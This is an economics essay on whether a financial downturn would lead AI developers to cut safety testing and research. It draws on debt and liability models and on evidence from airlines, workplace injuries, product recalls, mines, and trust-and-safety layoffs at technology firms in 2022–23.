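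A company is most tempted to gamble on safety when it is close to insolvency. Suppose a developer will have $50 billion at the end of the year and owe $60 billion. If it carries on carefully, its owners get nothing. If it instead releases a barely tested model, it has a one-in-five chance of ending the year with $120 billion and a four-in-five chance of ending it with $20 billion. The gamble leaves the company with $40 billion on average, $10 billion less than carrying on carefully. But the owners' average payoff rises from nothing to $12 billion, while the lenders' falls from $50 billion to $28 billion. If the company had $50 billion more in every outcome, the owners would refuse the gamble, because they would get $40 billion by being careful and only $30 billion on average by gambling.

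Lenders know this, and they protect themselves by charging more interest or writing limits into the loan. A borrower that wants to keep borrowing also has a reason to behave well. But Diamond found in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* that when enough borrowers are bad risks, reputation improves a borrower's behaviour only once that borrower has built up a good record. Frontier developers that depend on outside money are young companies, and OpenAI has no official credit rating, so reputation probably does little to restrain them.

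Debt can also discourage a company from paying for prevention even when it isn't tempted to gamble. Van Tassel's *Debt structure and environmental compliance* models a firm that can borrow to reduce its pollution but underinvests because of "debt overhang". The owners would pay for the improvement, but part of the benefit would go to existing lenders, whose loans would become safer. In the model, public enforcement has to reach a minimum level before the firm takes the harm fully into account, and that minimum rises with the size of the pollution. Once enforcement is strong enough, lenders add some private oversight through the loan contract. If AI works the same way, lenders won't police a developer's treatment of outsiders unless courts or regulators would make the developer pay for it.

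The amount a company could be made to pay also depends on its assets. Trout asked whether AI companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, which is about the most commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from 2025, he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, and that smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic seemed the start-up most able to raise the money. He left OpenAI's case open because its investors might put in more money or rush to get out.

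Anthropic has since accumulated far more than $20 billion in cash. For OpenAI, such a bill would equal the entire funding round it was struggling to complete, though it may still hold much of what it raised earlier in the year. A young company's ability to compensate victims thus depends partly on investor sentiment. A correction reduces both the sum it could be made to pay and its future value, which are both part of *V*.

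Trout also reports an opposing argument from the economist Randolph Beard. If an accident would bankrupt a company, any money it hadn't spent on prevention would go to the victims afterwards, so prevention effectively costs it less. The discount is roughly equal to the chance of an accident, so a 0.5 per cent chance takes half a cent off each dollar. This could matter to a firm that expects frequent accidents, but it has almost no effect on preparation for rare disasters.

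### When waiting becomes dangerous

Developers also differ in how a slump affects *d*, the cost of delay. Research spending provides some evidence, because research, like careful testing, takes money and time now for a benefit later. When sales are slow, a company loses little revenue by moving engineers from products to research, so it might do more research in a recession if it has enough cash.

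*Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) found, in data on individual firms, that research and development (R&D) rose in bad times at firms that could borrow freely. The tighter a firm's credit, the more its R&D rose and fell with the economy. This effect appeared only in sectors that depend heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets. OpenAI fits both descriptions, because it relies on investors' money and its most valuable assets are its models and its staff. Google fits neither, so the same recession could push the two companies' R&D in opposite directions.

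Aghion and colleagues also found that research spending at more constrained firms falls sharply in recessions and does not increase proportionally in upturns. If a research budget of 100 falls by 40 per cent in a bad year and grows by 20 per cent in the next good one, it recovers only to 72, and a second such cycle leaves it at about 52. Their data cover research in general, and much of an AI developer's research is meant to make models more capable. Safety research might fare worse than other research, because more of its benefit goes to people outside the company.

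A cut in safety research can raise the chance of an accident years later, even if the company never relaxes its testing. Suppose testing methods fail to keep up with new models, so that each unit of effort removes 39 per cent of the remaining risk, down from 63 per cent. With the other base-case figures unchanged, the developer would raise its effort from 3.0 units to 4.6, but the accident chance would still double to 1 per cent.

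A developer that may run out of cash has a more urgent reason to hurry. Trout describes a 2017 model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of poor profits or the cost of an accident. In either case the owners lose the firm's future profits as well as its current assets, so they want it to survive. The firm may take more care than is best for society if accidents are the main threat, but if poor profits are the main threat, it takes less care than is best for society and less than limited liability alone would predict.

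With a delay cost of 0.16, the company would accept an accident chance of 0.65 per cent. The fourth row of the table assumes that each unit of safety effort also adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance that the company runs out of cash, and that bankruptcy would cost the owners $40 billion, the same as an accident. Each unit then costs them a further $0.64 billion (1.6 per cent of $40 billion), which brings *d* to 0.8. The accident chance they accept rises by the same 1.6 points, to 2.25 per cent.

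A high valuation doesn't solve this problem, because bankruptcy also costs the owners more when the company is worth more. If the same developer were worth $100 billion, it would still accept about a 1.9 per cent chance of an accident. OpenAI had trouble raising money in autumn 2026 despite its high valuation. On this reasoning, the number of months a developer's cash will last is a better warning sign than its share price.

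Evans and Gilpatric assumed that a firm's profits cluster around one typical level. Trout points out that this may not hold for a firm making a major product launch, which could end in great success or failure, and that care may then rise and fall irregularly as the firm gets poorer. A developer whose future depends on its next AI model is in a similar position. Evans and Gilpatric also modeled harm to outsiders, such as pollution, where care brings in no revenue. If business customers will pay for a more reliable AI model, a delay for testing may recover part of its cost, so the survival motive threatens public protection more than product safety.

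Managers may have shorter time horizons than owners. Trout cites research on organisations which found that managers often resist safety spending when it conflicts with profits. They usually stay in a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. If an accident is equally likely to come to light in any of the next ten years, a manager who will leave after four has reason to count only 40 per cent of the expected loss. In the model this has the same effect as the $60 billion of debt, and it happens at rich companies too.

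### Doing less, but less carefully

A poorer company may also build and release fewer products. Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, model an energy firm that can default, has trouble raising money, and chooses between clean and dirty equipment. Polluting practices save the firm cash now but expose it to heavy liabilities later. As the firm becomes financially distressed, it has reason to pollute more per unit, but it also produces less, so its total pollution can rise or fall.

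An AI developer that releases three models a year, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident, runs a total risk of about 1.5 per cent. If a slump raises the chance to 0.65 per cent per release but the company can afford only two releases, the total falls to about 1.3 per cent. If the company is desperate for cash and accepts a 2.25 per cent chance per release, two releases carry a total risk of about 4.5 per cent, three times the level before the slump.

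The number of training runs is also only one measure of a developer's scale. A company short of money may train fewer models but sell each to more people, since serving one more customer costs much less than training a new model. That would reduce the dangers that arise in training and testing, and increase those that grow with use.

### When customers pay for safety

The models above mostly treat care as a cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a paper from October 2026, examines the part of safety that brings in money. It considers one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use the model as a chatbot, which might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation.

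The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then negotiates an access fee separately with each agency, the agencies add safety training of their own, and finally they decide how much to sell. An agency's cost for each unit sold is

*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, *N* is the effective amount of safety training, and *β* shows how quickly training reduces accidents. The formula has the same shape as the scaling laws for model error. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, and the provider gains from safety only through its fee.

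Competition generally makes the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents takes business from its rivals. But the provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value it creates. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates on its own. The provider invests more when it has more client firms, since one improvement serves them all. Fiercer competition between those firms can reduce the provider's investment, because it cuts their profits and leaves less money for safety.

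The paper does not model a slump, but its equations suggest that safety investment would generally fall if the market shrank. If *β* is 1 and the agencies still do some training of their own, halving the market cuts *N* by about 29 per cent and raises the accident rate by about 41 per cent. At first only the agencies cut back, because the provider's investment does not depend on the size of the market until the agencies have stopped their own training altogether. After that, the provider's investment falls too. Cheaper computing would have the opposite effect, because lower running costs expand the market and make accidents more expensive to the firms in it.

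In the paper's model, minimum safety standards never reduce investment. But a very strict standard could cut profits so much that the provider leaves the market, and a slump would make that more likely.

These results apply to ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and not to catastrophic risks, which the paper excludes. The main model assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents and that accidents do not harm its reputation, although an extension that makes the provider liable gives similar results. The model also assumes that the client firms are alike and that none gains enough from AI to drive the others out of business. Because the provider in the model has no debts and never runs out of cash, the paper cannot show what a provider under financial pressure would do. At most, it suggests that a developer with paying business customers will keep some product safety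 through a downturn.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models describe what is best for a company and its owners. In the small model, *V* leaves out any harm to other people that the company would not have to pay for. If an accident would cost society $1,000 billion in total, and care cost society the same as it costs the company, the best level of effort for society would be 5.3 units, with a 0.05 per cent chance of an accident. The developer in the base case, which has plenty of money, accepts ten times that risk. In the worst row of the table, the developer's risk is only four and a half times its base-case level. With these illustrative numbers, the usual gap between private and public interests raises risk more than the slump does.

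The models also assume that the company knows how dangerous its product is. If the developer believed *p*₀ was 1 per cent when it was 10 per cent, it would choose 0.7 units of effort in the base case and leave a true accident chance of 5 per cent. This mistake has a larger effect than any of the financial changes in the table. Trout reviews evidence that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that older firms in industries that have already seen disasters handle such risks better. He expects overconfidence to be common among AI developers, many of which are young and backed by venture capital.

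The models also don't account for executives' beliefs about AI risk, which could lead them to protect safety research at a loss or to cut it.

The small model also holds *d* fixed, but much of the cost of delay comes from what competitors do in the meantime. If every developer ran short of money at once, each would lose less by waiting. A developer that ran short alone would have to fall behind or take less care, because its rivals would continue at full speed.

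## Do companies in other industries take less care when their finances worsen?

Economists have studied this question in industries where governments count crashes, injuries and recalls. Most studies find that companies take less care when money is short, though the effect is usually modest. A few find no effect or the opposite effect.

It is hard to tell whether financial trouble causes workplace injuries. Bad management can cause both, and an accident can itself cause losses. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, describe an ideal test that would give extra money at random to one of two identical firms and then compare injuries at both. Researchers can't do this with real companies, so they look for events that come close.

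### Airline profits and accidents

Early studies of US airlines, including one by Golbe in 1986, found little connection between an airline's finances and its accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, suspected that these studies had too little data, because they covered only a few years and the big established airlines. She assembled records for 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986 and tested whether an airline's operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, predicted its accidents in the following year. An accident cannot lower the previous year's margin, so a link between the two would not be due to accidents reducing profits.

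Rose also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that changed for all airlines at once, such as better technology. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, one standard deviation in her data, was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the 1980s, that difference corresponds to 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The result was only borderline statistically significant.

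Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the period, because some airlines might have had managers who were good at both profits and safety. The link between profits and safety became stronger and more precisely estimated, so lasting differences between airlines cannot explain it. However, an airline's management could still have become worse over time, which would hurt both profits and safety.

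In Rose's estimates that compare each airline with itself, a 7.6-point fall in margin went with nearly a quarter more accidents at small airlines, about 15 per cent more at medium-sized ones and about 5 per cent more at large ones. She could not distinguish the figure for large airlines from zero, and accidents were too rare for her to be sure that the groups really differed. The difference was clearer in reports of lesser incidents, such as near misses. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer incidents at small airlines, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. These figures are less reliable than the accident counts because airlines do not report every incident.

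Golbe and the other early researchers studied the biggest airlines, so their failure to find a link between finances and safety agrees with Rose's result for that group. They may have found no link because none existed among those airlines, and not just because they had too little data. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite Dionne and colleagues (1997), who found that debt affected accidents only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets.

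Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10 per cent by which profits missed or beat the airline's goal, the chance of an accident fell by 7 per cent. An airline just short of its target can reach it by trimming maintenance or training, but such small savings do little for one that is far short. Rose's method could not have revealed this pattern because it assumed that risk moves steadily in one direction as profits fall.

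### A tax windfall and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw came closest to the ideal test, using US government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009. Their data included 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets, injuries at the same workplace rose by 5.6 per cent the next year, and injuries that kept people off work rose by 6.5 per cent. Injuries did not predict later debt, so they probably did not cause the borrowing. Something else that changed at the company could still have caused both.

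They therefore looked for money that arrived for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress gave US companies one chance to bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. Only companies with profits abroad could benefit, and they brought home $312 billion.

Cohn and Wardlaw treated workplaces as standing to gain from the law if their parent company had earned foreign profits from 2001 to 2003. They paired each of these workplaces with a similar one that did not stand to gain, matching on characteristics such as size and debt. Before the law changed, injury rates in the two groups had moved almost identically, once the researchers adjusted for other differences. They then subtracted one group's change in injuries between 2002–03 and 2005–06 from the other's, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as safety improving across the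 economy.

The injury rate fell further at workplaces whose parent company received a windfall than at the others. The difference was 0.0006 injuries per 1,000 hours, about 2.4 per cent of the average rate of 0.0247, or roughly one fewer injury a year for every 1,000 workers. The windfall equalled about 4 per cent of the company's assets. Scaled up to one standard deviation of cash flow, or 14.6 per cent of assets, the fall would be 8.7 per cent. Companies with more debt showed a larger fall, which makes sense if they had been shortest of money for safety.

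The researchers repeated the analysis with two other events. In the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt falling due could not easily refinance it. When oil prices rose, oil companies had more money to spend on their non-oil factories.

| Event | What happened to cash | Injury change for one standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Rose at companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fall | The researchers had to estimate how much cash reached US operations |
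| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Fell at companies with debt coming due | 11.9% rise | The two groups already had different injury trends |
| Oil prices, 2002–09 | Rose at other businesses owned by oil companies | 8.4% fall | Only 150 workplaces, from 19 companies |

The three events affected different companies, so a flaw in one test is unlikely to have produced the same result in the others. The results for serious injuries were less consistent, partly because serious injuries are rarer. A multinational might also have moved dangerous work abroad in the same years, which the matching could not detect. Even so, these tests are the best evidence that a lack of money itself reduces care.

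Filer and Golbe (2003) had found the opposite, with fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not compare workplaces with their own past, and that it measured violations rather than injuries. An indebted company could, for example, spend less on training without breaking any rule that an inspector checks.

Companies do not generally track what they spend on safety, so researchers could not observe cuts directly. Cohn and Wardlaw infer them from injuries, which requires data from thousands of workplaces and frequent accidents.

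### Pressure on companies that still have money

Profitable companies can also skimp on safety. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery on managers' decision, under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was highly profitable at the time.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether pressure to meet stock market analysts' profit forecasts affects worker safety, by comparing companies that met or just beat a forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. The sample was 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat a forecast, against one in 27 at the other companies,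 a difference of about 12 per cent, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After allowing for other factors, the gap was between 5 and 15 per cent.

The study's preferred explanation is that managers who expect to fall slightly short of a forecast make people work harder and cut discretionary spending. Companies that narrowly met their forecasts did have heavier workloads and unusual cuts in such spending. This study is less conclusive than the tax holiday test because no outside event determined which companies came close to their forecasts, and a busy period could raise both profits and injuries. But the pattern resembles Madsen's result for airlines, even though the two studies measure different harms in different data.

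Lenders can apply similar pressure. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, its lenders can usually demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workers' safety then gets worse and attributes this to cost-cutting. In theory, lenders can make a borrower more careful where courts and regulators would make it pay for harm, but in this case their wish for repayment seems to have mattered more.

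Outside attention does not always make companies less careful about safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where governance is weak and few workers belong to unions. Analysts may ask about safety as well as profits, and executives discuss safety more often when more analysts are on the call. Since its share sale, Anthropic has faced both analysts' forecasts and their scrutiny.

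### Recalls, empty shelves and hospitals

AI safety spending has to protect customers and the public as well as a company's own workers, so product recalls are relevant alongside workplace injuries. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. They tested this partly with two shocks that cut cash flow across whole industries, so bad management at individual companies didn't cause the shortages. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began also recalled products more often.

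However, a recall happens only after someone finds a defect and the company or a regulator acts on it. Xie (2021), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that carmakers with debt coming due delayed safety recalls substantially. If other companies do the same, recall counts understate the harm done in the months when their finances are worst. AI developers also choose when to disclose many of their incidents.

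The link between debt and product failures may depend on how strictly creditors can collect. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, which compares China and the United States, reports more product failures at indebted companies where enforcement is strict, but fewer where it is weak. Where enforcement is weak, companies could borrow to invest with less fear of default. Some of Anthropic's largest suppliers, such as Google, also own shares in it and might give it more time to pay than an ordinary creditor would.

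Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty*, used the records of government price surveyors, who visit shops every month, to find out when supermarkets were out of stock. Chains that took on heavy debt ran out of items 8 to 9 per cent more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5*. Safeway borrowed heavily in 1986 and cut its stock by $75 million within two years. Matsa estimated that the cut saved $19 million a year but cost the company about $68 million in long-run profit, as customers went elsewhere. The study concerns quality, not safety, and chains that chose to borrow may have differed from the others in ways the records did not capture.

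Competition can force shops to do better because shoppers can see empty shelves. *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) found that competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large chains by about a third. Safety is harder for customers to see. Savage calls it arguably the most important quality of air travel, but notes that airlines rarely compete on it openly.

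Studies of private equity funds, which typically borrow heavily to buy companies, also give mixed results. Fracassi, Previtero and Sheen, in *Is Private Equity Good for Consumers?*, found that makers of consumer goods raised prices by less than 1 per cent after a buyout and sold more products in more places, perhaps because their new owners gave them money to expand. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after buyouts. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity funds with 259 others, and found that infections, falls and other harms acquired in hospital rose by about 25 per cent after the purchase. Unlike shoppers, who can easily switch brands, patients can hardly judge infection control before they arrive. Buyouts bring new managers as well as debt, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of debt.

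### Distress and bankruptcy

Companies seem to treat customers worst while they are struggling to avoid bankruptcy. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) measured lost baggage and punctuality at US airlines. Quality fell when an airline was in financial distress, but bankruptcy had a different effect. They allowed for the possibility that poor service had caused the distress.

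Ciliberto and Schenone (2012), in *Are the Bankrupt Skies the Friendliest?*, used flights from 1997 to 2007 to study airlines under Chapter 11, the part of US law that lets a company keep operating while a court holds off its creditors. During bankruptcy, cancellations were 8 per cent lower than before the filing, long delays were 9 per cent lower, and the aircraft were 9 per cent newer. After the airlines left bankruptcy, delays returned to their old level and cancellations ended up 3 per cent higher than before the filing, but the aircraft stayed newer.

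The likely reason is that Chapter 11 relieves the shortage of cash. An airline can hand back old aircraft, cancel leases and replace labour contracts, and it flies fewer routes. It also has to win back nervous passengers. *Consumer Responses to Corporate Bankruptcy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes an experiment in which people would pay an airline 22 per cent less, and a carmaker 19 per cent less, when told that the company was bankrupt.

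These improvements may look larger than they were, because service had probably worsened before the filing. Ciliberto and Schenone tried to correct for this. They also left out companies that went straight into liquidation, and they measured punctuality rather than crashes. For an AI developer, bankruptcy could similarly cancel compute commitments that it would otherwise have to pay in full. But it can't rebuild a safety team whose members have already left, and it does nothing for people harmed in the months before the filing.

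### When high prices are more dangerous than low ones

A slump leaves companies with less money for safety, but it also reduces the revenue they lose by taking time for it, and this second effect can be stronger. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines, whose prices depend on world markets that no single mine controls. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also increases the revenue the mine loses for every hour it spends on maintenance or training instead of digging ore.

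When ore prices rose, mines had substantially more injuries and broke safety rules more often. When a mine had more cash but its ore was no more valuable, injuries fell. So a lack of money makes mines more dangerous, but a boom makes them even more dangerous, because managers don't want to stop production.

This is the best evidence from another industry that falling returns could make AI developers more careful. In the model of a single developer, the price of ore corresponds to *d*, the revenue lost by waiting. If demand for AI fell, a month's delay would lose the developer less revenue, and the mining results would predict more care. If investors withdrew while customers still wanted the product, the developer would have less cash but as much reason to hurry as before, and the mining results would predict less care.

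### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the US government set airline fares and controlled routes. Rose described the worry that this regulation had kept airlines safe by stopping them from competing on price. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* collected similar fears from the years after deregulation, including a lawyer's 1990 claim that intense price competition had damaged safety.

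Accident rates nevertheless kept falling. In Rose's data they fell by about 7 per cent a year between 1957 and 1986, allowing for other factors, and she found no increase in risk after 1978. After 2001, US airlines lost tens of billions of dollars, and United, Delta, Northwest and US Airways all went through bankruptcy. Yet from February 2009, when a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, until a collision over Washington in January 2025, no accident on a US airline's passenger jet killed more than one person.

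The long decline in accident rates is compatible with Rose's result for individual airlines. A 7.6-point fall in margin raised an airline's risk by about as much as one year of general progress lowered it. Twenty years of progress at that rate would cut the accident rate by about three-quarters, which would hide the effect of almost any bad financial year. In earlier work on the whole industry from 1955 to 1986, Rose also found no sign that industry-wide profits affected accident rates.

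Much of that progress came from outside the airlines. Manufacturers built better aircraft, and the government ran air traffic control and inspected maintenance. An airline that lost money still flew planes that other people had made safer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also limited how far an airline could cut some of its own costs, because it could ground aircraft that did not meet its standards.

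### Which way the differences push for AI

The most worrying difference from airlines is that the AI companies that would be short of money also run many of the research projects meant to make the next generation of models safer. A correction could therefore reduce both the care a company takes with its current models and the kind of industry-wide improvement that protected airline passengers when individual airlines struggled. Universities, governments and charities also do some of this research, but they rarely have access to the most capable models.

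Harms from AI can also be harder to trace. An air crash is public within hours, and investigators publish the cause. If a model helps a criminal write convincing fraud messages, the victim may never learn whether a model was involved, let alone which one. A developer has less reason to avoid cutting its testing if it expects that nobody will connect the harm to the cut.

The rarity of accidents also makes the effect hard to detect. A simple comparison would need about 1,400 accidents in each of two groups to distinguish a 7.4 per cent difference from chance. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and nobody keeps a full record of their accidents. Falling safety budgets could raise the risk by as much as falling profits did at Rose's airlines without anyone being able to prove it statistically, so a lack of such proof is weak evidence that the risk has not changed.

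AI developers face weaker inspection than airlines, so their care probably depends more on their finances. Rose offered two reasons why the largest airlines hardly reacted to lower profits: the FAA may have watched them more closely, and they may have found it easier to raise money. OpenAI is far larger than any of her small airlines, but it struggled to raise money in 2026, and most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary. It therefore resembles a small airline more than a large one under either explanation. Google has the financial advantages of a large airline, but no equivalent of the FAA oversees it.

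Workers and customers can penalise a company for carelessness in ways that strangers can't. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1 per cent lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, and they suggest that workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. Companies short of cash apparently accepted more injuries despite that loss, so AI developers are likely to cut public protection more than product safety, because carelessness about the public costs them less.

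The numbers from other industries cannot be applied directly to AI developers. OpenAI's quarterly loss is a margin of roughly minus 108 per cent, while the margins of Rose's airlines typically varied by less than 8 points, so her estimate is not reliable for a company so far outside that range. An AI start-up can also plan to lose money for years with its investors' approval, whereas an airline with such losses would soon stop flying. Cash in hand is probably a better measure of pressure on a developer than profit, which also makes the tax holiday a closer comparison than the airline data.

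Safety work in AI is often research. Cutting research should do less damage than cutting maintenance at first, because published testing methods don't wear out as valves do, but more in later years, once testing methods fall behind new models. Among Cohn and Wardlaw's companies, higher debt predicted more injuries for at least two years, so even in ordinary workplaces the effects of financial pressure continue long after it begins. The delay could be longer with research, and any harm from developers' cuts in autumn 2026 might not appear until several generations of models later.

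## What happened to safety work in earlier technology busts?

In a technology bust, investors turn away from a whole young industry while its companies are still learning how dangerous their products are. AI developers would be in that position after a severe correction. Airlines, mines and factories, by contrast, use mature technology, and usually only some of them run short of money at once. Technology busts are rare, and the best figures on safety spending during one come from social media companies, because US senators asked them for their budgets.

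### Social media and AI ethics teams, 2022–23

The Nasdaq Composite fell by a third in 2022, as interest rates rose and the pandemic's surge in online business faded. Technology companies, which had hired heavily during the surge, announced nearly 160,000 job cuts in 2022 and more than 101,000 in early 2023, according to Competition Policy International's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance*. Some of those laid off worked in trust and safety, enforcing platforms' rules against abuse and illegal content. Others worked on AI ethics, studying the harm that AI products might do.

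The table compares changes in these groups with changes across their companies. The company-wide figures for Microsoft and Google come from Fortune (2023).

| Company | Safety group | Change in the group | Change across the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ethics and society team | About 30 people in 2020, none by March 2023 | Almost 5% of staff cut |
| Google | Jigsaw, a unit that builds moderation tools | At least a third cut | About 6% of staff cut |
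| Twitter (now X) | Trust and safety | 30% cut | About 80% of employees gone |
| Snap | Safety and moderation workers | 27% fewer from 2021 to 2023 | About 20% of employees cut in 2022 |
| Meta | Safety and security spending | About a sixth lower in 2023 | 22% fewer employees over 2023 |
| Discord | Trust-and-safety spending | 64% higher in 2023 | 4% of staff cut in August 2023 |

Small specialist teams did worst. Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers foresee how AI products might hurt people. The company cut it to about seven members in October 2022, mostly by transferring people, and closed it five months later, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022 while trying to control costs, Fortune (2022) reported. These stories probably exaggerate the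 typical cut, because journalists rarely write about teams that carry on.

Figures for whole safety departments show a milder pattern. In *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024), X, formerly Twitter, did not dispute Senator Dick Durbin's statement that it had cut its trust-and-safety staff by 30 per cent and its safety engineers by 80 per cent. Elon Musk, who bought the company in October 2022, has said that he reduced its total staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. Safety engineers were therefore cut at about the same rate as the company as a whole. Safety staff overall were cut much less, because most of them were contracted moderators whom Musk kept. Twitter is also an unusual case because the purchase left it with about $13 billion of debt, which makes it more like the leveraged buyouts of hospitals and shops than a company in an ordinary slump.

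Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, gave the clearest figures. Snap's *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024) puts its safety budget at $131 million in 2021, $164 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023. The 2023 cut was 18 per cent, in a year when revenue stayed at about $4.6 billion. From 2021 to 2023 its safety workforce shrank from 3,051 to 2,226 while its daily users grew from 300 million to 400 million, so the number of safety workers per million users fell from about ten to fewer than six. The entire reduction in staff fell on contractors, whom a company can let go quickly, while the number of Snap's own employees in these jobs rose from 148 to 163. Better software may explain part of the change, since it lets fewer people review more posts.

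Meta told senators that it spent about $5 billion on safety and security in 2021, $6 billion in 2022 and $5 billion in 2023, and that around 40,000 people worked on safety throughout. Meta (2024) gave no finer breakdown, and with figures this round, the 2023 cut could be anything from nothing to nearly a third. Meta's total costs were about $88 billion in both 2022 and 2023, so safety probably made up a smaller share of them in 2023.

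Discord, a chat service that was still growing, instead increased its spending on safety staff and tools from $54.7 million in 2022 to $89.6 million in 2023, according to its *Questions for the Record* (2024). It was a private company that had raised $500 million just before the downturn, so it could afford to spend more. Even so, it told senators that monitoring livestreams would take resources away from other child-safety work. Its figures stop just before January 2024, when it cut 17 per cent of its staff.

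### Why the ethics teams went

Microsoft was not short of money when it told its ethics team in October 2022 that much of the team would move elsewhere. John Montgomery, a vice president, said the reason was pressure from the company's leaders to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed", according to a recording that Platformer obtained. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it won from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day. If the 30 people in the original team cost $300,000 each a year, their combined pay would equal less than two days of that revenue. Delaying a launch could therefore have cost Microsoft far more than the team's wages.

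Companies denied that they were abandoning the work. Google called the reports about its responsible AI staff inaccurate, and Microsoft said that "hundreds" of its people still worked on AI ethics (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Meta said that most of its Responsible Innovation staff had moved to product teams. Ethicists on product teams can influence a product early, but they usually answer to the manager who wants to ship it. Before Microsoft launched an image generator, its ethics team suggested blocking prompts that used living artists' names. Employees told Platformer that the company did not adopt the idea, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns.

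Outsiders offered other reasons for the cuts. Duffy (2023), in *'It's an especially bad time'*, quotes a researcher who thought Twitter had given other companies "cover" by cutting first. If a company's reputation depends on how it compares with its rivals, a slump that hits everyone makes cuts less damaging to each company's reputation. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, suggested that executives who were criticized however much they spent had begun to doubt the spending was worthwhile. There were also few new US laws to prevent the cuts.

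Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, dismissed about 15 per cent of the people who monitored abuse and closed a new AI ethics team, according to former employees in Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023). A former employee told Duffy that managers felt able to cut because they had hired more outside contractors to handle complaints. Those contractors dealt with abuse after users reported it, and users would have noticed within days if that work had stopped. The staff who left had been rewriting policies to prevent abuse.

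### What the cuts did to users, and whether companies reversed them

In *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), Hickey, Fessler and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure the effect on a platform. They collected English-language posts containing slurs from the start of 2022 to June 2023, used software to remove the less hostile ones, and compared the rest with a sample of ordinary posts. Weekly hate speech was about 50 per cent higher after Musk bought the company, and likes on such posts rose by 70 per cent, while overall posting rose by 8 per cent.

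But the increase began just before the purchase, so the staff cuts cannot have started it. Musk also changed the rules and restored banned accounts, and many users left for other platforms. Hickey and colleagues say they cannot attribute the rise to any particular policy. X told senators it suspended 12.4 million accounts for child sexual exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million the year before. That could mean better detection, more abuse or both.

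Some companies later rebuilt part of their safety staff. In early 2024 X had about 2,300 people on trust and safety and aimed to hire 100 more in Austin, Texas. Microsoft told Duffy that it had set up new responsible AI teams and expanded them. These additions did not restore the old arrangements, and the largest platforms went on to cut human reviewers long after their finances had recovered. TikTok reduced its trust-and-safety staff in 2025 and again in 2026 (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). By June 2026 AI did half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to raise that to 90 per cent by the end of the year (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026).

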